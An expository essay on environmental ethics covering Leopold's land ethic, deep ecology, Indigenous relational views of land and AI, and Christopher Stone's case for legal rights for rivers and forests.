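As a young man, Leopold shot wolves because he thought this would leave more deer for hunters. He changed his mind after seeing mountains without wolves, where starving deer had stripped the trees. His best-known case was the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona, which Millstein describes. About 4,000 deer lived there until around 1910. After people killed many of the predators and suppressed fires, the herd grew to 100,000 by 1924, according to Leopold's figures. Famine then killed 60 percent of the deer in two winters. By 1939 only about 10,000 were left, on land that could feed fewer deer than before. The ecologist Graeme Caughley challenged this account in 1970, but Dan Binkley and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2006 and supported Leopold.

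Suppose wardens on such a plateau could prevent a famine by shooting thousands of deer. A sentientist might support this if shooting caused less suffering than starvation, but would prefer contraceptive darts if they worked. Under Taylor's rule of noninterference, the wardens should leave the herd alone, unless the people who had killed the wolves owed restitution to the plateau's other wild organisms. For Leopold's followers, the damage to the plateau itself is a further reason to shoot the deer.

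The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in *Animal Liberation* (1980), took this reasoning furthest. He made the good of the biotic community the ultimate measure of right and wrong, so killing deer could be a duty, not merely permissible. On this view, an animal's worth depends on what it contributes to the whole. Honeybees have a stronger claim than rabbits because so many plants need bees, even though rabbits have richer mental lives. The lynx deserves special care because it is rare and a predator. A herd of cattle can be as much of a blight as a fleet of off-road vehicles. The teaching notes *Leopold's Land Ethic* give a similar example, in which a deer contributes far less to a longleaf pine forest than an endangered red-cockaded woodpecker does.

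### The charge of environmental fascism

Callicott applied the same logic to people. He wrote that an individual deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and that there were already more than four billion humans. He suggested that, allowing for body size, there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. The writer Edward Abbey had said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake, and Callicott defended him on the grounds that he was perhaps only dramatising the point about numbers.

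Tom Regan, an American philosopher who defended animal rights, condemned such views as "environmental fascism" in 1983. He imagined a choice between killing a rare wildflower and killing a human being. If the flower contributed more to the biotic community, Leopold's maxim would seem to favour killing the human. Tiehm's buckwheat might well be such a flower. The objection applies to any person or AI system that takes the maxim as its only rule.

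Callicott later called his own essay "infamous" and wrote a correction to its excesses. In his later theory, people belong to nested communities, like the rings of a tree. The family is at the centre, and around it are the town, the nation, humanity and finally the biotic community. Each new ring adds duties without cancelling the older ones. In 1999 he proposed two rules for conflicts:

- Duties to closer and older communities take priority over duties to larger and newer ones.
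- Duties that protect stronger interests take priority over duties that protect weaker ones.

When the rules conflict, the stronger interest takes priority. The rules forbid shooting people to save the plateau, since humanity is the closer community and hardly any interest is stronger than a person's interest in staying alive. They still allow the deer cull. Callicott's own example was logging in the ancient forests of the Pacific Northwest. He sided with the forest, even though the loggers belong to a closer community, because they can find other work and nobody can replace a forest that took many centuries to grow. His reasoning works only if the forest, or something living in it, has interests strong enough to outweigh the loggers'.

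Millstein thinks Regan misread Leopold by treating two sentences as the whole of his ethic. Leopold published more than 500 articles, essays and reports, and in the essay containing those two sentences he called for respect for "fellow-members" as well as for the community. He also described ethics as growing by additions, so duties to the land would come on top of duties to people.

On Millstein's reading, Leopold is not a fascist, but it is unclear what respect for an individual deer involves. He hunted, and when he wrote that birds should continue "as a matter of biotic right", he was discussing the disappearance of songbirds, not the death of a single robin. Millstein accepts that her reading makes policy harder, because people have to balance the claims of individuals against those of the land. The wardens would know that both the deer and the plateau count, but they would still have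 to work out how many deer to shoot.

### Whether an ecosystem has goals

In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen argued that ecosystems can't have moral standing even if plants do. A plant might have standing because it pursues goals, but he thought an ecosystem's apparent goals are only by-products of what its organisms do. Biologists illustrate the difference with a herd of fast deer. Each deer is fast because speed helped its ancestors escape predators, while the herd is fast only because its members are.

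A burnt forest's regrowth is a by-product of what its plants and animals do, even though the forest seems to be healing itself. Aspens sprout from their roots because sprouting helped earlier aspens to reproduce, and birds spread seeds because they eat fruit. Neither behaviour evolved to restore the forest. According to Cahen, such by-products can't give a forest interests, so nobody has duties to it.

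He allowed that ecosystems might have goals if natural selection acted on whole communities. In 2000 researchers reported something like such selection in a laboratory: they had repeatedly chosen soil communities by how well plants grew in them, and over time the communities' effect on the plants had changed. But a wild forest doesn't normally produce offspring forests that compete with other forests' offspring, so these experiments give little support to the idea that a forest has goals.

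Rolston, who defended duties to species, argued that ecosystems have *systemic value* because they are the processes that produce everything with intrinsic value. He compared them to a goose that lays golden eggs. He acknowledged the objection that ecosystems lack an organism's unity, since young pines smother one another, black walnuts poison their neighbours, and a chokecherry feeds blackbirds only because they spread its seeds. But he thought it a mistake to demand that unity from an ecosystem, which is a different kind of thing.

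The ecologist Jonathan Newman, in *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, rejects this kind of argument because producing something with intrinsic value shows only that the producer is useful. Newman was responding to a statement in which 33 ecologists listed considering the intrinsic value of ecosystems among their profession's responsibilities. He accepts that an ecosystem can function well or badly, for example in how it recycles nutrients, but denies that anything is good or bad *for* it. A biocentrist could reply that drought is bad for a tree even though a tree doesn't have experiences. Cahen's objection is harder to answer because Cahen accepts the biocentrist's account of trees but still excludes forests.

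Holists have a fallback that doesn't depend on whether ecosystems have interests. Callicott held that nothing has value unless somebody values it, but that people can value land for its own sake, as most parents value their children. Newman accepts a similar view, in which an old forest can be valuable in the way a work of art is. This would give people who value the Kaibab a reason to regret what happened to it, but it wouldn't show that anyone had wronged the plateau.

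### After the balance of nature

Early in the twentieth century, the American ecologist Frederic Clements compared plant communities to organisms that grow towards a stable maturity. Many ethicists relied on a similar idea. In 1988, Rolston called homeostasis, a system's tendency to keep itself steady, "the paramount law in ecological theory" (quoted in an article published by OpenMind).

Since the 1970s ecologists have emphasized fire, storms, drought and chance much more. Pollen from old lake beds shows that North American trees spread north at different speeds after the last ice age, so many familiar mixtures of forest species are only a few thousand years old. If ecosystems have no natural resting state, a duty to preserve their stability seems to protect something that never existed.

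Leopold is less vulnerable to this objection than some of his followers. He wrote that "the balance of nature" poorly described what little people knew about the land. He defined the land's health as its capacity to renew itself, and Millstein follows the historian Julianne Warren in arguing that Leopold meant something close to this by "stability". A forest that burns and grows back is stable in that sense. The Southwest, as Leopold described it, was unstable because grazing left poorer plants, which held the soil less well, and the resulting erosion left poorer plants still.

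Callicott instead changed the maxim in 1996, proposing that an act is right when it disturbs the biotic community only on normal scales of space and time. Cutting down a whole mountainside in one season would be wrong, even though lightning has always burnt small patches of forest. The new wording fits the science better, but it leaves open why the normal scale should be the right one. In a dry region where erosion is normal, people might do better to slow it.

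Millstein connects "integrity" with preventing the extinction of species, but land can lose species and stay healthy. Leopold's example was western Europe, where some large animals had disappeared, farms had replaced swampy forests and many foreign plants had arrived, yet the soil was still fertile and the rivers flowed normally.

Removing an invasive species can force a choice between the two aims. Tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia, has displaced native trees along many rivers in the American Southwest, and the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher now nests in it. In 2010 the U.S. Department of Agriculture stopped releasing a beetle that eats tamarisk, partly to protect the bird. Restoring the native plants would improve the river's integrity in the long run, but removing tamarisk too quickly could wipe out the flycatcher. Under Leopold's maxim, managers should consider both effects, but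 the maxim doesn't specify which should count for more.

### Shallow and deep ecology

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess thought that better rules for land use wouldn't be enough unless people also changed how they see themselves. In *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement. A Summary* (1973), he distinguished two kinds of environmentalism. *Shallow ecology* fights pollution and the depletion of resources, mainly for the health and affluence of people in rich countries. *Deep ecology* joins that fight but also holds that all forms of life have, "in principle", an equal right "to live and blossom". Naess included the qualifier because any realistic way of life involves some killing.

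He also included social aims, such as local self-government and an end to exploitation by class. For example, if equipment that cuts pollution makes necessities more expensive, it widens the gap between rich and poor, and he thought ecologists should count this against it. He acknowledged that these values don't follow logically from ecology, though ecologists' knowledge and way of life in the field had inspired them.

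In 1984 Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions drew up an eight-point platform for the movement, which Naess (1986) explained in detail. In paraphrase, it holds that:

1. Human and nonhuman life have value in themselves, and the value of nonhuman life doesn't depend on its usefulness to people.
2. The richness and diversity of life contribute to this value and are also valuable in themselves.
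3. People have no right to reduce this richness and diversity except to satisfy vital needs.
4. Human life and cultures can flourish with a substantially smaller population, and nonhuman life needs such a decrease in order to flourish.
5. People interfere too much with the nonhuman world, and the situation is rapidly getting worse.
6. Policies must therefore change, with deep effects on economies, technology and ideas.
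7. People should value quality of life over an ever higher standard of living.
8. Anyone who accepts these points has a duty to help bring about the changes.

Naess and Sessions used "life" loosely enough to include rivers, landscapes and ecosystems. They left "vital needs" vague so that people in different climates and societies could interpret it for themselves. This makes their platform easier to accept but harder to apply. For example, its supporters could disagree about whether lithium from Rhyolite Ridge for electric cars meets a vital need.

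The platform gives no argument for its first point because Naess wanted Buddhists, Christians and secular philosophers to be able to support it for their own reasons. Drengson (2001), in *Education for Local and Global Ecological Responsibility*, complains that critics confuse the broad deep ecology movement with Naess's personal philosophy, Ecosophy T. The two are distinct, so a supporter of the platform needn't accept Naess's theory of the self, the most controversial part of his thought.

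### Care for nature as care for oneself

Naess thought telling people to make sacrifices for nature works badly. He observed that as children grow up, they come to identify with family and friends, so harm to these people feels like harm to themselves. He saw no reason for this identification to stop at human beings. He thought people who identify with a river will protect it as readily as they protect their own bodies, and won't think of this as a sacrifice.

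Naess's best-known example was a flea that jumped off a lemming and landed in acid under his microscope. He couldn't save it, and as he watched it struggle he felt a painful compassion, which he attributed to seeing something of himself in the flea. The philosopher Andrew Light summarises Naess's idea more strongly, saying people should go into nature to realise that the self is indistinguishable from it.

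The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood, who as Val Routley had co-written the 1979 attack on human chauvinism, objected to this widened self. If a man is indistinguishable from a rainforest, the forest's needs are his, but his needs are also the forest's, so a developer could claim that whatever is good for him is good for the forest. If the self only expands to include the forest, caring for the forest is still a kind of self-interest. Plumwood thought people should recognise nature as continuous with them but also separate, with needs of its own. Andrews reports that, for Plumwood, genuine respect for nature depends on acknowledging differences in kind.

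Naess had a partial answer. In a 1973 paper, he described organisms as knots in a net, whose relations with one another partly make them what they are. Such a relation still requires two distinct things. He later wrote of walking a narrow ridge between dissolving individuals into a whole and treating them as isolated atoms. But if the river remains distinct from the person, its good can conflict with the person's, and Naess then needs a reason to protect it that doesn't reduce to self-interest. Identification also varies a great deal from person to person. Many people may feel at one with a river they grew up beside, but few will feel that way about a humpback chub.

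### A critique from India

In 1989 the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha criticised deep ecology, especially its American form, from the perspective of poorer countries. He argued that the contrast between anthropocentrism and biocentrism does little to explain environmental destruction. He blamed overconsumption by rich countries and urban elites in poor ones, together with militarisation, and thought neither had much to do with whether people valued nature for its own sake.

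Guha also thought that exporting the American ideal of wilderness would do harm. India is long settled and densely populated, and its poor farmers have long depended on its forests. His main example was Project Tiger, a network of reserves that international conservation groups had supported. Setting up the reserves meant moving villages off their land, and he described the result as a transfer of resources from the poor to the rich. He contrasted the project with the Chipko movement, in which Himalayan villagers hugged trees to stop commercial logging and protected both the forest and their livelihoods.

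Naess could point out that in his 1973 paper he opposed the destruction of human tribes and cultures as much as that of seals and whales. Millstein rejects the idea, which she thinks Guha shared, that Leopold mainly wanted to create reserves without people. Leopold wanted some wilderness, but he also wrote at length about farms and forestry. These replies show that ecocentrism doesn't require evicting villagers, though officials might still use the language of intrinsic value to justify it.

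Newman illustrates this risk with an imaginary rainforest reserve where an Indigenous community has long hunted and cleared small plots. To protect the forest for its own sake, the managers ban further clearing and restrict hunting. People who think the forest and the community both have intrinsic value may still disagree about these rules. To settle this, they need to know how much weight to give each claim, and neither Leopold nor Naess gave a method for working that out.

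### The call for fewer people

The platform's fourth point caused the most anger. In the mid-1980s Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical group Earth First!, told an interviewer that the best response to famine in Ethiopia was to let nature find its own balance and let people starve. He later said he regretted the remark. The American social theorist Murray Bookchin cited remarks like this as evidence that deep ecology was hostile to human beings and ignored the social causes of hunger.

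Foreman's remark conflicts with the platform, whose first point is that human life has value in itself. Naess expected the population to fall slowly through lower birth rates, and thought rich industrial societies had the strongest duty to reduce their numbers. In a 1982 interview he suggested an eventual maximum of about 100 million people, reached without revolution or dictatorship. A gradual fall in births needn't wrong anyone, since people who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

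Governments can still pursue such a goal cruelly. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure or by force. But populations can also shrink without coercion. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall, largely because people are choosing to have fewer children.

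The claim that human cultures could flourish with far fewer people is plausible, since many did so in the past. The claim that other life *requires* a smaller human population is harder to defend, because the damage people do also depends on how they live. As Taylor's argument about diet implies, a smaller population that ate a lot of beef could leave less room for wildlife than a larger one that ate mostly plants.

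## Indigenous views of land as kin

Naess hoped that people would learn to identify with rivers, but in many Indigenous traditions people are already related to them, by descent or ancient agreement, and this relationship determines their obligations. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a collection written mostly by Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers, says there is no single Indigenous perspective, because each community's knowledge grew out of its own territory.

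### Māori descent and guardianship

*Whakapapa*, literally "to place in layers", is the Māori account of how all things are related by descent. A chart in *Papatūānuku’s children*, from Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, shows children of the earth and the sky as the ancestors of people, birds, forests, fish, winds and water. Another Te Ara chart, *Whakapapa of rocks and stones*, traces stone back to the god of the forest and the goddess of mountains and cliffs. A person's family tree therefore includes rivers. In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene notes that *whenua* means both land and placenta, and that the usual way of asking who someone is can translate as "who are your waters?"

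*Kaitiakitanga* is the guardianship that goes with this kinship. According to Te Ara's *Kaitiakitanga*, by the Māori scholar Te Ahukaramū Charles Royal, a guardian (*kaitiaki*) is a person or group that the tribe with authority in the area recognises as one. For example, a sub-tribe may be the guardian of a particular lake. Royal adds that the first guardians were gods and that animals can also be guardians. A summary of the ethics of the Ngāti Kahungunu people, published by New Zealand's Department of Conservation, places a guardian's duty to the treasured thing itself ahead of duties to its present users and to future generations.

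The guardians can impose a *rāhui*, a temporary ban on fishing, harvesting or entering a place. In one of Watene's examples, the Te Kawerau ā Maki people restricted access to the Waitākere forest to slow a disease that kills kauri trees. She notes that communities impose these bans even when they themselves are worse off as a result.

Watene's people, Ngāti Manu, lived on the coast at the mouth of the Taumārere river until 1845, when British forces imprisoned their chief and destroyed their homes. They moved inland to the Kāretu valley and lost more land after the fighting ended. Watene writes in *Kaitiakitanga and Climate Change* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that the Taumārere is now one of the most polluted rivers in New Zealand. A family that moved to the valley last year might want the river clean just as much, but wouldn't share this history with it.

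### Pachamama and sumak kawsay in the Andes

For many Quechua and Aymara people, *Pachamama*, usually translated as Mother Earth, is a being who feeds them and whom they must feed in return. Families bury or burn food and coca leaves for her and pour out maize beer, especially in August, before planting. Watene describes reciprocity with nature as fundamental to *allin kawsay*, the Quechua idea of good living.

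*Sumak kawsay* is a related phrase in Kichwa, the form of Quechua spoken in Ecuador. Luis Macas, a Kichwa lawyer who led Ecuador's main Indigenous federation, said it means the fullness of life of a whole community, and thought the usual Spanish translation, *buen vivir* ("good living"), was too weak. Carlos Viteri Gualinga, from the Kichwa community of Sarayaku in the Amazon, wrote in 2002 that his people had no concept of development as a path from a worse condition to a better one. In 2018 Sarayaku published the declaration *Kawsak Sacha* ("Living Forest"), which describes the forest as a community of living beings with whom people communicate.

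### Reciprocity and place-thought in North America

In *Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans* (2013), Vanessa Watts, an Anishnaabe and Haudenosaunee woman, recounts the Haudenosaunee account of creation. In it, Sky Woman fell through a hole in the sky, birds lowered her onto a turtle's back, and the land grew as an extension of their bodies. Watts insists that this happened and is neither myth nor parable. *Place-thought* is her term for the idea that land is alive and thinks, and that people and other beings get their power to act from its thoughts.

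Watts says that what scientists call ecosystems are better understood as societies, whose members have ethics and make treaties with one another. She would reject Roelofs's point about the tick and the deer, because she thinks animals choose how to live together. In her account, humans arrived last and had to make agreements with those already there. The results of these agreements depend on the place, so only nations with access to the sea have whale clans. She also quotes the Anishnaabe elder Fred Kelly, who says that people are part of Grandmother Earth and can no more sell her than sell themselves.

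Robin Wall Kimmerer, a botanist and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, gives more practical rules in *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013). Gatherers should ask permission, never take the first plant or the last, take only what they need and give something in return. One of her students tested whether picking harms sweetgrass, which basket makers gather. She picked half the plants in some plots and none in others. After two years the harvested plots were thriving and the untouched ones were declining, probably because picking made room for new shoots. This is one study of one plant, but it raises a problem for Taylor's rule that people should leave wild organisms alone.

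### Aboriginal Australian Country

Aboriginal Australians use the word *Country* for a particular people's land together with its waters, plants, animals, ancestors and law. The Kombu-merri and Waka Waka philosopher Mary Graham (2008), in *Some Thoughts about the Philosophical Underpinnings of Aboriginal Worldviews*, sums up this outlook in two precepts, "The Land is the Law" and "You are not alone in the world". She explains that Creator Beings rose from under a bare plain, shaped the landscape by fighting, dancing and travelling across it, and taught the first humans to look after it. The beings then went back into the ground at places that are still sacred. Each person carries part of the essence of one of these beings and is responsible for renewing the plants and animals connected with it.

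Ambelin Kwaymullina writes in *Seeing the Light* (2005) that the Ancestors gave every form of life its own way of living, the Law, so that the world they had made would continue. The Yolngu leader Galarrwuy Yunupingu, quoted in Spirituality & Practice's *Wisdom from the Earth*, said his people can feel sorry for land as they would for a person who has been hurt.

Graham (2023) argues in *The Law of Obligation, Aboriginal Ethics* that Western ethics goes wrong by starting from an individual who asks how to live. She writes that if Aboriginal thought had an equivalent of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", it would be "I am located therefore I am".

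### Duties that come from a relationship

Theories of moral standing start with what an entity is like. If a tree qualifies because it has a good of its own, so does every other tree, and everyone has the same basic duties to all of them. In these four traditions, duties start with a person's relationship to a place. A Ngāti Manu guardian has duties to one river that she doesn't have to another, even if the two are physically identical.

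The duties are also mutual. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista gives the example of two brothers, both named Hāloa. The elder was stillborn, and the taro plant, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. The younger was the ancestor of later generations. As taro, the elder brother feeds the younger one's descendants, and they tend him in return. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when *poi*, a paste made from taro, is on the table.

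This approach avoids the problem of scope that biocentrists face. According to Royal's entry, kaitiakitanga extends to cloaks, jade clubs and books of genealogy because they belong to all the descendants of their first owner. Nobody has to show that a cloak has interests or conclude that every cloak in the world deserves the same care.

A sentientist will object that a relationship creates duties to the other party only if that party can matter morally. Parents owe their own child more than they owe other children, but a man who has loved his car for thirty years owes the car nothing. Graham has an answer in *Relationist Ethos*, where she says that people are forever obliged to look after the land because it brought them into being and keeps them alive. Fondness alone wouldn't create that obligation. But people usually owe gratitude to someone who meant to help them, and Graham's reasoning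 would seem to create obligations to the sun as well, since it also keeps everyone alive.

This objection has no force for people who believe that the land gives knowingly. Others could say that the duty is owed to the ancestors who looked after the river and the descendants who will need it. That is a serious reason to protect the river, but it makes the duty to the river indirect. The relational account therefore needs a theory of moral standing unless the land is a party to the relationship in some fuller sense than a car is.

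### Whether "non-sentient" is the right label

Watts says that, from an Anishnaabe perspective, a river perceives and contemplates its own flowing, so anyone who calls a river non-sentient has already rejected part of what she believes. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite, one of Arista's co-authors, quotes her grandfather, Standing Cloud, who said that the stones in his hand were ancestors who see what happens in the world and want to help. If a river or a stone were sentient, sentientists would have to count it, so part of the disagreement is about facts rather than ethics.

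The scientific case for sentient plants is weak, and the case for sentient rivers is much weaker because a river has no cells or nerves. Watts would reply that this assumes a Western view of where thought can occur. A sentientist doesn't have to accept her alternative, but shouldn't read her claims as symbolic, which is the reading she objects to most.

Some of the traditions also classify things in ways that don't match the distinction between sentient and non-sentient. Archer Pechawis, another co-author, explains that Plains Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate but a record isn't, and certain toys become animate while a child plays with them. Neither category is better, and things in both have a place in the circle of kinship.

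We can owe something to an ancestor who is no longer aware of anything. Most people think they have duties to dead grandparents, and Feinberg accepted that promises made to the dying still bind after the death. The comparison between land and ancestors is limited, because the grandparents once had a point of view and a sceptic will say that a mountain never did.

### Whether the duties bind outsiders

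If duties to land come from descent, it is unclear whether outsiders, such as a mining company from another continent, have any. Māori writers distinguish general care from guardianship in the full sense. Del Wihongi, quoted in NZASE's *Tiakitanga* (2023), a resource for science teachers, says that everyone on the planet has a role as a guardian, but that a kaitiaki must be Māori because of the responsibilities the word implies. Graham is more inclusive, saying that anyone who wants to look after land can adopt the Aboriginal ethic of custodianship, since everybody lives on land somewhere.

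Outsiders also have a duty not to wreck other people's relationships, and this duty needs no special metaphysics. A stranger has no parental duties to a child but still mustn't stop the parents from caring for it. Similarly, a company that poisons a river prevents the river's guardians from fulfilling their duties to it. This reason is only as strong as the relationship, so it gives little protection to places that nobody is close to, such as much of the deep sea. Whakapapa could fill some of that gap because it includes everything. Watene mentions stories that connect Polynesian voyagers with the Southern Ocean and Antarctica.

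### The "ecological Indian"

In 1971 a famous American television advertisement against littering showed a Native man, played by the son of Italian immigrants, shedding a tear over a polluted landscape. In *The Ecological Indian* (1999), the American anthropologist Shepard Krech attacked the stereotype of Native Americans as natural conservationists, arguing that they had sometimes overhunted and wasted game. Many Native scholars thought he exaggerated and gave opponents of Indigenous land rights an argument to use.

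Royal writes that Māori hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction and burnt large areas of forest before Europeans arrived. But an ethic can be sound even if people have broken it, or worked it out only after doing damage. A ban on fishing makes sense only if people would otherwise take too many fish. Graham says there never was a paradise, Indigenous or otherwise, and she thinks possessiveness comes more naturally than sharing, which adults have to teach.

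The stereotype also does harm by holding Indigenous communities to a standard that no community could meet. People who expect them to be natural conservationists may dismiss a community as inauthentic for wanting jobs or electricity.

### Disagreement over mines, oil and dams

At Thacker Pass, another lithium deposit in Nevada, the Fort McDermitt Paiute and Shoshone Tribe signed a benefits agreement with the mining company in 2022. People of Red Mountain, a group that includes members of the tribe, opposed the mine because they consider the place sacred and the site of a massacre of their ancestors. In Manitoba, four Cree nations became partners in the Keeyask dam, although some of their members objected to flooding more of the river system they depend on.

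In Ecuador the disagreement involved Viteri, one of the best-known writers on sumak kawsay. By 2013 he was a member of the governing party and chaired the legislative commission whose report backed oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park. His home community, Sarayaku, had fought oil companies for years and had won a case against Ecuador at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2012.

Such disputes don't show that the idea of kinship with land is insincere or empty, since families can disagree about how to care for an elderly parent without doubting that they owe the parent care. But kinship doesn't determine how to weigh a new clinic against a flooded valley, a kind of problem that Leopold and Naess also left unsolved. Relational views do give some guidance on who should decide. Graham emphasises consensus and elders' knowledge, while Māori guardians answer to the tribe with authority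 over the place. An outsider who quotes only the community members who agree with him bypasses these ways of deciding.

### Borrowed words without land

Some governments have written these ideas into law. Ecuador put sumak kawsay in its 2008 constitution, then expanded mining and oil drilling. Bolivia passed a law on the rights of Mother Earth in 2010, and the next year its government pushed for a road through TIPNIS, an Indigenous territory and national park. Coca growers and some local communities wanted the road, but lowland peoples marched against it, and police broke up the march.

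New Zealand's 1991 planning law used the word kaitiakitanga, which was not common until then, according to NZASE. The law originally defined it as guardianship, including "the ethic of stewardship", without saying who the guardians were. After objections, Parliament amended the definition in 1997 to guardianship by the Māori people of an area according to their own customs. Roberts, Norman and colleagues (1995) had warned in *Kaitiakitanga* that taking single Māori words out of context often debases their meaning.

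Ordinary conservation can have a similar effect. Landowners in New Zealand often protect habitat with permanent covenants, but Predator Free Rakiura's *Māori and Biodiversity* explains that these may be unacceptable on Māori land because they take decisions away from later generations. A government fund therefore offers covenants that owners can renew every 25 years. An ecocentrist might prefer the permanent kind, which protects the forest whatever its owners come to think. But in a guardian's view, her grandchildren cannot look after the forest properly if they have no say over it.

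A state accused of appropriation can respond by returning land or authority as well as using the vocabulary. If it keeps both the land and the authority, it leaves out the central part of the idea, since these traditions are as much about who must care for a place as about the care it needs. This criticism applies to governments, not to the ideas themselves.

### What Indigenous scholars say about AI

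*Making Kin with the Machines* was a reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Lewis and three colleagues criticised the manifesto for putting human flourishing first, and proposed a "circle of relationships" that could include AI systems as well as animals, rocks and wind. All four stressed that they weren't speaking for their communities. Arista suggested calling AI *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, to encourage people to treat AI as they would anything that nourishes them.

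Pechawis raised the idea of accepting AI as kin at a dinner party in 2018. He reported that most of his friends there, who came from several Native nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had already advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, the Cree language keeper Pechawis consulted, would accept an AI as a relative and immediately said how to address one, for instance as *nisîmis*, a younger sibling. But Goulet added that he would treat it differently from his grandchild, as he would a baby giraffe. Pechawis worried less about rogue machines than about AI that served governments and companies with the values behind colonisation.

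Kite's contribution has the most to do with land. In Lakota thought, she writes, people can't create spirits, so if a machine has one, it came from elsewhere. She is sure, though, that computers are made of materials from the earth. A relationship with AI is therefore also a relationship with the mines and the stones, and it has to start with them to be ethical. At Rhyolite Ridge, that would mean considering the ridge itself before the trucks.

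The 2020 position paper came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi and turned some of these ideas into guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should partner with specific communities, design systems to understand how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and consider the ethics of hardware from when its materials are extracted to when they return to the earth. Communities should also control their own data. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group doesn't offer a single rule on whether an AI has a place in the circle of relationships, because that depends on each community's protocols. It also criticises existing AI guidelines for treating cultural values as secondary to supposedly universal ones.

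The collection presents Indigenous control of AI as complicated and sometimes harsh. Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori scholar, asks in the title of his chapter whether AI is "the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples". A short story by the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf imagines a sovereign Hawaiʻi where visitors must use an AI guide, with penalties for speaking other languages in most public places and social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

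According to the working group's website, Indigenous AI, the workshops led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences, directed by Lewis and Whaanga. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, they and Ceyda Yolgörmez argued that AI research rests on too narrow an idea of intelligence, and that Indigenous knowledge could broaden it. In January 2025 the chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote to Alberta's premier to object to plans for a huge AI data centre on the Nation's traditional territory, citing water and a lack of consultation. So some of the conflict over AI and land is about data centres, regardless of the models' values.

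Other recent writers draw on these ideas from outside Indigenous traditions. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), an anthropological critique of how developers try to align AI with human values, cites Aboriginal songlines as a model of shared responsibility. Songlines connect people with the particular country they must care for. The paper recommends giving affected communities more power to interpret their own values. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025) cites *Making Kin with the Machines* and calls for protecting Indigenous ways of life from corporate technology. But Paul also says that technology should enable all people to reach all parts of the Earth. Te Kawerau ā Maki would be unlikely to accept this, since they have asked people to stay out of a forest.

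Language models make this kind of borrowing much easier. In a 2016 essay quoted on the blog Reading and Walking, the Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd objected to scholars using Indigenous stories and laws with no Indigenous people present to hold the scholars to account. A model trained on those stories can repeat them to people anywhere without belonging to the place they come from. By Wihongi's standard, a model can't be a local guardian, though it can tell a user who the guardians are and what kaitiakitanga means.

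## How laws give rights to rivers, mountains and nature

A Māori guardian may have a duty to a river, but she can't take a polluter to court in the river's name unless the law lets her. The American law professor Christopher Stone (1972) made the best-known proposal for such a law in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, which argued for giving legal rights to forests, rivers, oceans and the natural environment as a whole. He expected people to find the idea absurd, but pointed out that rights for women had once seemed absurd too. In 1875 a Wisconsin court refused to let a woman practise law because it thought nature had made women for raising children. The comparison shows that a proposal can sound absurd and still be right, but it doesn't establish that rivers should have rights, because the court was ignoring a woman's interests and it is disputed whether a river has any.

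### Three tests for holding a right

Stone's minimum requirement was that some public body be willing to review what people do to an entity. He then added three tests. An entity holds legal rights only if:

1. it can bring legal action itself, through a representative if necessary;
2. the court takes injury to it into account when deciding whether to grant a remedy;
3. the remedy benefits it.

He illustrated them with two societies that allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a man who beats his slave and collect the loss in the slave's market value. In the other, the slave can sue, the court measures the damages by the slave's suffering, and the slave keeps the money. Both laws discourage beatings, but only the second gives the slave a right.

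Stone thought American law treated a polluted stream like the slave in the first society. Usually only landowners downstream could sue, and they might not bother if each lost just $100 a year. If they did sue, the court weighed their losses against the polluter's costs and ignored the fish. Any money the court awarded went to the landowners. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the landowners who sue lose only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the factory can pay the landowners and keep polluting.

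Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who can't manage their own affairs. A conservation group could apply to be a stream's guardian, inspect the stream, sue on its behalf and spend the damages on repairing it. Nature could still lose under this system. In one example, a nuclear plant saves a million homes a dollar each per year, but its warm water threatens a rare sea urchin, and preventing this would use up the whole saving. Stone thought the cost was too high, and suggested that the plant's owners might establish a colony of urchins elsewhere.

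Tiehm's buckwheat fails the first test, because the groups trying to save it sued in their own names. It comes closer to passing the other two, since the case depends partly on whether the mine would jeopardize the species, and an order stopping the mine would protect the plant. A strong conservation statute can therefore do much of what Stone wanted without creating rights. He acknowledged that lawmakers could, without mentioning the rights of trees, let more people sue and make judges weigh ecological harm. But he thought people find it hard to value a thing for its own sake until they have given it rights.

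When Stone wrote, the U.S. Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could challenge a Disney resort planned for Mineral King Valley in California. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such laws and cases, the club lost, but Justice William Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue.

### What makes something a legal person

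Companies such as Ioneer are legal persons, which means the law treats them as having rights and duties of their own. A company's factories belong to it, not to its shareholders, and it can outlive its founders. Stone answered the objection that streams can't speak in court by saying that companies, cities and infants can't either, and that lawyers speak for them.

Legal persons needn't all have the same rights. American companies can own land, but they can't withhold evidence on the grounds that it might incriminate them. Courts have also treated ships as parties to cases. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a ship used for piracy, even though its owners hadn't known about the piracy, because the case was against the ship, not its owners.

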